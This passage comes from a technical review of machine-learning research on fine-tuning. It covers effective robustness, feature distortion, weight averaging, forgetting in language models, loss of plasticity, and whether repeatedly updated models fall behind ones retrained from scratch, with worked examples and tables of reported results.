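This advantage is what Taori and colleagues call effective robustness, accuracy on shifted data beyond what the score on the old test set predicts. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured it after every pass through the fine-tuning data. For the prediction, they fitted a line to the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested. They used the logit of each accuracy p, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) and works much like the probit scale:

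logit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

CLIP originally scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. The formula predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness was 5.9 points. With the trained classifier, CLIP scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 75.9% on ImageNetV2, where the formula predicts 75.8%. Its gain on ImageNetV2 was 5.8 points, half of the 11.6 points expected from an ordinary model that improved as much on ImageNet.

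Andreassen and colleagues tracked networks during fine-tuning, most of which had been pre-trained on a much larger dataset than the one used for fine-tuning. Some were pre-trained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet, while others were pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. In each case, effective robustness peaked at about CLIP's level in the middle of fine-tuning, then declined. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

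By the end of fine-tuning, the network had lost all its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Results on one shifted dataset therefore do not reliably predict results on another.

During the decline, accuracy on the new images was still rising, but more slowly than the network's ImageNet accuracy would predict. Stopping at the peak would give a network with unusually high accuracy on ImageNetV2 for its ImageNet accuracy, but lower accuracy on both than at the end of training.

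The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining collections. An intermediate round of training lowered it. Networks trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, and then on the standard 1,000 categories, peaked about one point lower on CIFAR-10 than networks that skipped the second step.

At its peak, the best of these networks also made different mistakes from ordinary ones. It correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet test images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong, or about 10% of them. Andreassen and colleagues looked through the 237 and found no pattern.

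Several methods were tried to keep the robustness until the end of fine-tuning, including changing the order of easy and hard examples, but none worked. The pattern changed little with the learning rate or with the choice between training the whole network and training only its last layer.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

The last layer of a classifier turns the network's internal numbers, called features, into a choice of category. A new task usually needs a new last layer, which starts from random weights. Developers can train only this layer, which leaves the features unchanged, or train the whole network at once. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why training the whole network at once can harm accuracy on other datasets.

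Their argument uses a network with two layers and no curves or thresholds, only multiplication and addition. In the smallest version, an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂. The lower layer combines them into one feature, and the last layer multiplies it by v:

output = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose the correct output is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1. These features are perfect, because v = 2 would give the right answer for every input. Now suppose x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning data. This might happen if x₂ described something that appears only in sketches and the data contained only photographs.

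If we train only the last layer, v rises until v × b₁ = 2. Since b₁ is still 1, v ends at 2, and the network's output for x₂ is also correct, although the training data included no examples of x₂.

If we train everything, starting from v = 0, each small step depends on the remaining error e = 2 − v × b₁:

- v changes in proportion to e × b₁.
- b₁ changes in proportion to e × v.
- b₂ does not change, because x₂ is always zero.

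So v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1 if the steps are small enough. Training stops when v × b₁ = 2, and the two conditions together give v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The network is now right on all the fine-tuning data. But for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it gives 1.25 × 1 = 1.25, where the correct answer is 2. Fine-tuning has changed the features for x₁ but not for x₂, so no single v gives correct answers for both.

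Stopping earlier would not help, because the output for that input equals v, which rises from 0 to 1.25 and never comes near 2. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for larger linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the last layer starts at random or at zero, full fine-tuning always has some error, throughout training, on inputs outside the directions its data cover. Training only the last layer ends with no such error. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on familiar data because it can correct the features.

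The remedy is to train in two stages, first the last layer alone and then the whole network. In the example, the first stage ends with v = 2 and no error, so the second stage changes nothing.

They compared the three methods on real networks. The familiar data in this table come from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

| Test data | Whole network | Last layer only | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
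| Familiar data, average of six datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted data, average of ten datasets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on STL (similar classes, other pictures) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Trained on American satellite images, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
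| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on the re-collected CIFAR-10 images | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Training only the last layer gave higher accuracy than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions were the re-collected CIFAR-10 images and ImageNetV2, where full fine-tuning reached 71.5% and last-layer training 69.7%. Feature distortion is therefore an unlikely cause of the accuracy drops in the replications. It matters when new images differ from the training data much more than the replications' images did.

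Most of the last-layer method's average advantage comes from three of the ten datasets, where it led by about 18 to 24 points. One of the three is the sketch task, where full fine-tuning also did worse on familiar sketches, possibly because there were only about 20,000 training images. The two-stage method was less accurate than full fine-tuning on familiar satellite images, at 51.8% against 56.5%.

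Kumar and colleagues also tested the explanation. To check whether early stopping would solve the problem, they chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data, which nobody could do in practice. Full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the last layer alone. They then measured how far features moved during full fine-tuning on a set of animal pictures. Features moved by an average of 0.0188 for familiar animals and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. In the linear theory, features outside the training data do not move at all, so the measured difference has the right sign but is much smaller than in the theory. The two-stage method moved both sets of features about a twentieth as much.

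### When the whole network should be trained

Later results vary more. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on pictures in six styles, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. On styles outside the training data, training only the last layer gave the lowest average accuracy (61%), and full fine-tuning gave the highest (73%).

Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on average, but their theory allows for this result, because the last-layer method does better only if the pretrained features already suit the task. When they repeated the animal test with a pretrained network that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored 71% on unfamiliar animals and the last-layer method scored 66%.

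The choice of pretrained model also mattered for recordings of brain activity. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning did worse than a classifier trained on fixed features in 28 of 109 conditions. With the pretrained model EEGPT, fine-tuning did worse in 19 of 24 conditions, and by 5.1 points on average over all 24. With CBraMod, it did better in 19 of 25, with an average gain of 5.9 points. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion but does not try the two-stage method or any other remedy that might have confirmed this.

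The two-stage method may protect pretrained features less than its inventors hoped. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) tested it on small two-layer networks with thresholds and found that it distorted the features about as much as full fine-tuning, though the two-stage method did better on new data. In these experiments the last layer alone could not learn the new task, so a large error remained when the second stage began, and the features had to change to remove it. Training the two layers at very different speeds caused almost no distortion.

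### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues leave fine-tuning as it is and change what happens afterwards. They take each weight of the original network and the same weight of the fine-tuned network, and combine them:

new weight = (1 − a) × original + a × fine-tuned

If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after it, then a = 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is a single network that takes no longer to run than the original or the fine-tuned one. Varying a from 0 to 1 gives a range of networks between those two.

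The fine-tuned network started from the original one, and accuracy stays high all along the path between their weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights gives one that does no better than guessing. The next table shows results for the largest CLIP model after fine-tuning all its weights on ImageNet. The last column is the average over ImageNetV2 and the other four shifted datasets in the first table.

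| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP (a = 0) | 76.6% | 70.5% | 73.4% |
| Halfway (a = 0.5) | 86.8% | 79.5% | 76.9% |
| Fine-tuned (a = 1) | 86.2% | 76.8% | 68.6% |

The halfway network is better than both ends of the path in every column. By Andreassen and colleagues' formula, it lies about 1.8 points above the usual line on ImageNetV2, while the fine-tuned network lies almost exactly on the line.

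Averaging the fine-tuned network with the original produced a better model than fine-tuning alone, even for the task fine-tuning was meant to improve, and took no further training. Fine-tuning alone still raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet and 6.3 points on ImageNetV2. It lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 points on the other four shifted datasets, but the averaged model was slightly more accurate than the original on all four.

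Wortsman and colleagues recommend a = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data, so the improvement does not come from choosing a to suit the test images. Using the best value for each column would raise the results by at most another half point. Setting a = 0.5 also improved a fine-tuned CLIP on all seven datasets where they measured accuracy on the fine-tuning task, for example from 91.6% to 93.3% on types of car. It added 1.7 points on the re-collected CIFAR-10 images.

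Averaging the weights may help because the two networks make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues studied this in a simpler version where fine-tuning changes only the last layer, so averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs. The original CLIP tends to be more confident on sketches and sculptures, and the fine-tuned classifier on ImageNet photographs, so the more accurate of the two usually determines the combined prediction. In this version, averaging the weights equally reduced ImageNet accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. The method also needs an original network that can already attempt the task.

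Their experiments also show that tuning can reduce accuracy on shifted data without overfitting to the test images. Two learning rates gave fine-tuned networks that differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted data. Raising the learning rate from a very small value to a moderate one increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy on the shifted data by 8. A developer who looks only at ImageNet accuracy would choose the higher rate, and accuracy would also improve on new photographs of the same kind as ImageNet's.

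Averaging can also replace choosing between several fine-tuned versions of a network. *Model soups* (2022) reports that averaging networks fine-tuned with different settings often gives higher accuracy than picking the one with the best validation score.

Newer methods have improved little on this. The method in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reached 82.9% on ImageNet with a smaller CLIP model. Its average accuracy on shifted data was the highest of the methods compared, 0.2 points above weight averaging.

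*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to language models fine-tuned on worked solutions to mathematics problems. As fine-tuning goes on, a model's first answer gets better, but its answers become more alike, so extra attempts at a hard problem help less. Averaging the weights of an early and a late version kept the accuracy of the late one and much of the variety of the early one. When trained further with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data than either version did.

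### Forgetting, narrower features and overfitting

A fine-tuned model can do worse than expected on new data for several reasons. Adaptive overfitting inflates only its score on the familiar test set. Forgetting makes the model worse at something it could do before, such as a different task, and developers can check for this by rerunning the old test. Fine-tuning can also leave the model with narrower features, so that it still does the new task on familiar kinds of input but relies on details that are missing or misleading in other kinds. On those other inputs, it is less accurate than a model that learned the task while changing its features less or using them better.

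CLIP's results fit the last description best. Overfitting to ImageNet's test images would not have raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 5.8 points. CLIP's image network was unchanged, so it could not have forgotten anything. Only the classifier's use of the network's features had become narrower.

Andreassen and colleagues found that reducing forgetting during fine-tuning does not necessarily make a network more robust on the new task. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and by the time it reached 92% accuracy there, its ImageNet accuracy had dropped from 69% to 39%. When they repeated the fine-tuning with ImageNet pictures mixed in, a technique called replay, the network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet. However, its effective robustness on the re-collected CIFAR-10 images was no higher than without replay.

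### What language models lose

Forgetting is the more common concern with language models, because they have many skills besides the one a developer wants to improve. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning lowered scores on general skills, such as following instructions, by 33.2 points on average. One model improved from 40.6% to 65.0% accuracy in mathematics but stopped giving answers in the format the user asked for.

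Fine-tuning on one subject can lower accuracy even in closely related subjects. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion weights did worse in all 14 subjects of a general-knowledge test after fine-tuning on LIMO, a small set of mathematics problems. Its score fell by 12.0% in engineering, 5.7% in physics and 0.9% in mathematics itself.

Other skills can also improve. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one pass of training on a set of worked solutions raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on the 2024 AIME problems from 14.7% to 44.3%. The model also did better at programming, and its general knowledge score rose from 61.8% to 69.3%, but its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3%.

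A model's score can drop even when it still has the knowledge being tested. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) taught a model one set of facts and then another. Accuracy on the first set dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the old facts and tested it on the other half. The model recovered the other half even though the retraining did not include it, so most of the knowledge was still there.

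In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that a model can recover some forgotten facts without seeing any old examples. They trained a model on invented biographies, then on new ones whose answers resembled only some of the old answers. Recall of the other old facts collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still learning the new facts, then slowly and permanently declined. They think the first updates shift the internal representations of all facts in the same direction, towards the new answers, which hides the old facts but preserves the differences between them. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shared shift interferes, so training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes to the representations of individual facts add up and cause the permanent loss. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the model's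 representations, the collapse disappeared.

Part of the apparent loss can come from a model giving the kind of answer it learned for the new task. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught models that handle both images and text five skills, including counting objects and reading clocks. After learning to count, a model was more likely to produce numbers when asked to describe a picture. It recovered some of the accuracy it had lost on other tasks when they taught it another skill.

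Zhu and colleagues found that how much fine-tuning lowers accuracy on other datasets depends heavily on which weights are trained. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which selects and combines information from the input, and a feed-forward part, which more directly influences the choice of the next word.

| Weights trained | Change on the new skills, in points | Change on eight other benchmarks, in points |
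|---|---|---|
| The whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward part, except its output weights | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention part only | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Image network only | +9.6 | −10.8 |

Training only the feed-forward part, except its output weights, avoided most of the forgetting and barely weakened the new skills. It balanced old and new skills at least as well as weight averaging did.

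### Why some training forgets less

Accuracy on other datasets depends on the training examples as well as the weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy answers that somebody else wrote, while reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful answers more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, science questions, software tool use and a robot task. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old skills.

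They trace the difference to how far the model's answers move. If the original model gives answer y a probability p(y) and the fine-tuned one gives it q(y), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. A fine-tuned model that gives each answer 50% of the time has a divergence of 0.02 from the original. One that gives the second answer 95% of the time has a divergence of 1.14, although it is just as correct. Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original because it starts from answers the model already gives, whereas a model trained to copy answers can be given answers from any source.

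Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. The divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever method they used. In language models the figure was 71%. When the researchers trained the small network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers a model learns from, and supervised fine-tuning can share it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but in its simplified simulations supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when the original model's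 answers formed a single cluster.

The usual advice for limiting forgetting is to lower the learning rate, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that higher rates can improve the new skill but cause substantial losses elsewhere. According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), lowering the rate reduces forgetting, but the model learns the new task less well. In the Qwen3-14B-Base experiment, a rate five times lower gave worse results. After one pass, the instruction-following score was 40.5% instead of 54.3%, and general knowledge had fallen below its starting level. A second pass restored general knowledge to 69.4% but barely improved instruction following, so a single measurement early in fine-tuning can be misleading.

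Replay works more reliably. Developers often lack the original training data, but a language model can generate similar text itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used such text to add a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × change in predictions on the replayed text

The change in predictions is again the KL divergence, and λ sets its weight. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The penalty almost entirely prevented the loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. It worked as well with text generated by the model itself as with text from another model's training data. The penalty also made training faster by allowing a high learning rate without much forgetting.

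Replay cannot help when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English and some Spanish, then fine-tuned them on more Spanish. A model first trained on 20 word fragments per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. One trained on 17,000 per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with the penalty. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) also found that longer pretraining can make later fine-tuning more damaging. Its theory predicts the most harm when the new task is very different from the original training.

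## Does a model updated many times fall behind one trained from scratch?

A spam filter gets new examples of the same task every week, and each time its developers must choose between continuing to train from the current weights (a warm start) and training again from random ones (a fresh start). A fresh start on all the data takes more compute each time because the data keep growing. Warm starts take less compute, but in some experiments they produced a model several points less accurate than a fresh one trained on the same examples, while in others the two performed about equally well.

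### Half the data first, then all of it

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, randomly split a training set in half. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving, then continued training it on both halves. They trained a second network on both halves from the start, beginning with random weights. Both networks had the same images by the end of training, and the halves came from the same distribution, so neither missing data nor a distribution shift can explain any difference between the networks.

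The table shows accuracy on held-out images for networks trained with Adam, a popular training algorithm. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN contains photos of house numbers.

| Model and data | After the first half | Warm start on all the data | Fresh start on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 31.5% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
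| ResNet-18, SVHN | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 36.1% | 39.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 31.8% | 33.3% | 33.8% |

On CIFAR-10, adding the second half of the training data raised test accuracy by 7.5 percentage points for a ResNet trained from scratch, but by only 3.9 points for a warm-started ResNet, which continued from the weights it had learned on the first half. Both networks fit their training images equally well, so the warm-started one could still learn the new images, but it was less accurate on images outside the training set. Warm-starting reduced the accuracy of logistic regression very little. That model has only one layer, and its training moves toward the same solution from any starting point.

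All these accuracies are low because Ash and Adams used a small, fixed learning rate and trained without the crops and flips that developers usually use to vary the images. The size of the gap may therefore not be typical.

When CIFAR-10 was supplied in batches of 1,000 images, with retraining after each batch, the warm-started network fell further behind the one trained from scratch as the data accumulated. Even a few passes over the first half of the data harmed the final result.

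Among combinations of four batch sizes and three learning rates, some warm-started networks matched fresh ones but took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had in effect discarded the first round of training. Weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and two other forms of regularization did not close the gap between warm-started and fresh networks, because they helped fresh networks too.

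### Shrinking the weights and adding noise

The remedy that worked is called shrink and perturb. Before each new round, it changes every weight as follows:

new starting weight = λ × old weight + a small random number

With λ = 1 and no noise, this is an ordinary warm start. With λ = 0, it is close to a fresh one.

Ash and Adams think it works by balancing the influence of old and new examples. A trained network is already very confident about the images it has learned, so they hardly change its weights, while new images cause large changes. Shrinking the weights reduces this confidence but largely preserves the network's answers. Suppose a simple three-layer network scores the correct one of two classes 5 units above the other, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence. Multiplying each layer's weights by λ = 0.6 reduces the difference to 0.6³ × 5 = 1.08. The network still picks the same class,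 but with only 74.7% confidence. The correction an example causes is proportional to the missing confidence, which has risen from 0.7% to 25.3%, so the old image now has nearly 40 times as much influence on training.

In the experiment with batches of 1,000 images, using λ = 0.6 with a little noise gave the same accuracy as a fresh start, and training was much faster. Some smaller values of λ gave even better accuracy than a fresh start. Adding noise without shrinking worked less well. In one test, the best warm start with noise alone reached 54.4% in 165 minutes, while fresh networks averaged 55.2% in 34 minutes.

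*When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) used similar settings on a fixed dataset, with λ = 0.4 and noise equal to 0.1 times a new set of random weights.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on much longer sequences of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. For each task, they trained a convolutional network for 250 passes through 1,200 small images and tested it on 200 others. They kept the network's weights for the next task, except in the last layer, which they reset.

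The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The baseline was a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Because its only layer is reset for every task, it trains from scratch each time and its accuracy does not decline.

The deeper networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they had fallen to about the level of the linear network, or below it at some learning rates. The learning rate affected when the decline began, but the decline was large at every rate tested. Results are averages over 30 runs with different sequences of tasks.

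This is a loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn from new data. It differs from forgetting, which lowers accuracy on old tasks. Dohare and colleagues tested each network only on the task it had just been trained on, so they did not measure forgetting.

A second experiment directly compares updating a network with training one from scratch. An 18-layer residual network first learned five of the CIFAR-100 classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. The training set kept all the images of earlier classes, and at every stage another network was trained from scratch on the same classes. The updated network was more accurate at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the fresh network. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy on a class did not depend on when the network had first learned it.

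### What changes inside the network

To look for causes, Dohare and colleagues ran an experiment that needed less computation. It had 800 tasks, each scrambling the pixels of the MNIST digits in a different way. Three other things changed as learning declined.

- Some units stopped responding. The units in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative. If that happens for every image, training no longer changes the unit's incoming weights, and it may stay inactive for good. At one learning rate, up to 25% of units were inactive by the end.
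- The weights grew steadily larger, which tends to slow learning.
- The units became more alike, so the network had fewer distinct features to build on when a new task began.

These three changes don't fully explain the decline. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made it worse but had little effect on any of the three. The decline was worse still with Adam, and about 60% of units were inactive.

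The researchers' own remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few little-used units while training goes on. It keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

Occasionally, the method picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no immediate effect on the network's output. Its score also starts at zero, so the method protects it from another reset for a fixed number of updates. Resets are rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one every 200 updates.

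With this method, the updated CIFAR-100 network no longer fell behind the fresh one, and almost no units became inactive. The method also gave the best results on the pairs of ImageNet categories. Shrink and perturb, applied at every training step, did well on the pairs but closed only part of the gap on CIFAR-100. Weight decay alone kept the network improving on the pairs for at least 5,000 tasks.

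Dohare and colleagues found a similar collapse in a simulated walking robot that learned by trial and error. It improved for about three million steps, then got worse until it failed at every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed. This case is harder to interpret because the robot's own behaviour determines the data it learns from.

These were small networks by current standards. In the MNIST experiment, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. Dohare and colleagues also say the problem may not appear when there are only a few tasks.

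### Longer pretraining of language models

A long first round of training may by itself make a language model harder to update. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* tested this by fine-tuning successive snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the snapshot trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard question sets. It performed about as well as a snapshot trained on half as much text. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

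All the snapshots came from one training run, so the learning rate also differed from one snapshot to the next. To remove this difference, the researchers trained separate small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens each. They added the same amount of random noise to the weights of every model. The noise did more damage to models that had trained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

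Even with the best learning rate for each of six new tasks, very long pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting ordinary web text for four of the tasks, and worse at the new task itself for two.

They explain the effect with a linear network that learns strong features before weak ones. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the network's error. But if someone later adds noise to the weights, the noise also acts through that feature and adds c × σ, where c depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. Together,

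change in error = c × σ − σ²

If c = 1, a feature of strength 3 lowers the error by 6, while one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. The network learns the weak features last, so extra training helps at first and does harm later. A similar result provably holds for fine-tuning when the new task differs enough from the old one. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delays the harm but also limits what the network can learn.

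### A law for reusing trained models

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how the length of the first round affects a long second one. In more than 450 runs, they trained models with 15 million to 1 billion weights on D₁ tokens of web text, and then on D₂ further tokens. The second round used either computer code or mathematics, or it used web text again after they had enlarged the network, for example by stacking a copy of its layers on top. For a model of a given size, this formula fitted best:

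loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. When the first round of training is longer, the factor with α₁ gives the second round a better start, but the term with α₃ makes each additional token in the second round less useful.

In the combined fit for networks doubled in size, α₂ is 0.119 and α₃ is 0.003. After a first round of 10 billion tokens, the exponent of D₂, the amount of data in the second round, is −0.119 + 0.003 × 23.0 = −0.050, so doubling D₂ reduces the first term of the formula by 3.4%. After a first round of 100 billion tokens, the exponent is −0.043 and the reduction is 2.9%.

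These diminishing returns are milder than the OLMo result, where longer pretraining made the final model worse. Liew and Kato compared one-billion-weight networks built from half-sized models that had trained on 9 or 74 billion tokens. After 148 billion tokens in the second round, the network with the longer first round had a loss 0.008 lower. After 258 billion, the gap was 0.004. The formula predicts that the order will eventually reverse, but they found no clear evidence of this, even when they gave a tiny model far more training text relative to its size.

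With small amounts of data, enlarging a network by stacking worked better than training one of the same final size from scratch, but beyond a certain point the network trained from scratch had the lower loss. For a model with 100 billion weights, the estimated crossover is at about 13 trillion tokens in each round, an extrapolation from models at least a hundred times smaller.

The cause is unclear. Models trained longer in the first round had larger gradients (the weight changes computed from the training data) in the second, which may make training harder. But their weights did not grow steadily with the length of the first round, so at least one of the signs that Dohare and colleagues found is missing.

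### Updating with old data mixed in

In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) compared updating a model as new data arrived with retraining one from scratch. They assigned dates to 12.7 billion pictures and captions from the web and trained CLIP models on subsets of them in seven yearly steps from 2016 to 2022. One method trained a fresh model every year on all the data so far, with a computing budget that grew with the data. If one update takes one unit of computing, the seven fresh models need 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 units and seven updates need 7.

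The table gives results for the middle of the three dataset sizes. The last column shows how often the models matched pictures to the right captions, and captions to the right pictures, on data from years before the latest training step.

| Method | Total computation | ImageNet | Average of 28 tests | Matching on earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start, new data only | 1 | 44.7% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
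| Warm start, all old data replayed | 1 | 48.9% | 48.0% | 62.1% |
| The same with extra computation | 1.5 | 53.0% | 51.3% | 63.0% |
| Fresh model every year | 4 | 53.6% | 50.4% | 64.3% |

With replay and some extra computation, the updated model scored within about a point of the model trained from scratch on ImageNet and slightly better on the average of all tests, using less than 40% of the computation. Developers may not be able to keep all their old data, but keeping only part of it lowered accuracy only slightly. With a replay buffer no larger than the newest year's data, ImageNet accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 48.9% with all the old data.

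A model trained from scratch needs more computation than a single update uses. On a smaller collection of Flickr pictures with four yearly steps, a model that restarted from random weights each year with only enough computation for an update reached 5.2% accuracy on ImageNet. The warm-started model with full replay reached 29.3%. Updating can therefore be far better when the computation budget is fixed and small, even though Ash and Adams found it worse when both networks train until they stop improving.

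Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for text in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They trained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then updated it on either 300 billion tokens from another English collection or 200 billion tokens of German. They replaced some of the new text with replayed old text, which kept the update the same length. They trained the fresh models from scratch on the old and new collections together.

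| New text | Method | Loss on old text | Loss on new text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Update without replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| English | Update with 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| English | Fresh model | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| German | Update without replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| German | Update with 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| German | Fresh model | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

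With replay, the updated models match the fresh ones on average, but are slightly worse on the old text and slightly better on the new. German differs more from the old text than the new English text does, and it needed more replay. Not counting the first model's training, updating took half as much training as starting fresh for English and 40% as much for German. Ibrahim and colleagues also report that a model with 10 billion weights, updated on the English text, matched a fresh one.

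The learning rate also mattered. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training, in this case to a tenth of its maximum. When Ibrahim and colleagues kept it at that level for the update, the model forgot least but did not learn the new text as well. They got the best results on new text by raising the rate again and then lowering it gradually, as in the first round. A higher maximum improved learning but increased forgetting, so replay was also necessary. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that if developers lowered the rate further with each update, it would eventually be too small. Garg and colleagues also got better results by using the same maximum rate in every round than by reducing it from round to round.

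Training a model many times on the same small collection of old data can do harm. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, studied language models with an added lookup table for short sequences of tokens. With each new pass through the same text, these models improved on the training text, but the gap between their training loss and their loss on unseen text jumped. The gap stayed small in models without the table. Ibrahim and colleagues used old data differently, mixing some of it into a large supply of new text.

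### Why the results differ

Three of the image experiments compared an updated network with one trained from scratch and kept all the old data in the training set, so a lack of replay can't explain the differences between the two networks. One is another test by Garg and colleagues, who randomly divided ImageNet into up to eight parts and added one part each round. Their network trained from scratch reached 80.9% accuracy.

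| Experiment | Rounds of training | Shortfall of the updated network |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Adams, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2 | 3.6 points |
| Garg and colleagues, ImageNet | 2 | 0.1 points |
| Garg and colleagues, ImageNet | 4 | 0.3 points |
| Garg and colleagues, ImageNet | 8 | 0.9 points |
| Dohare and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 20 | 5% |

Ash and Adams probably found a large gap after only two rounds partly because they used a small, fixed learning rate. Garg and colleagues normally returned to a high rate in each round. Ash and Adams could also close the gap with other settings, but doing so saved no time.

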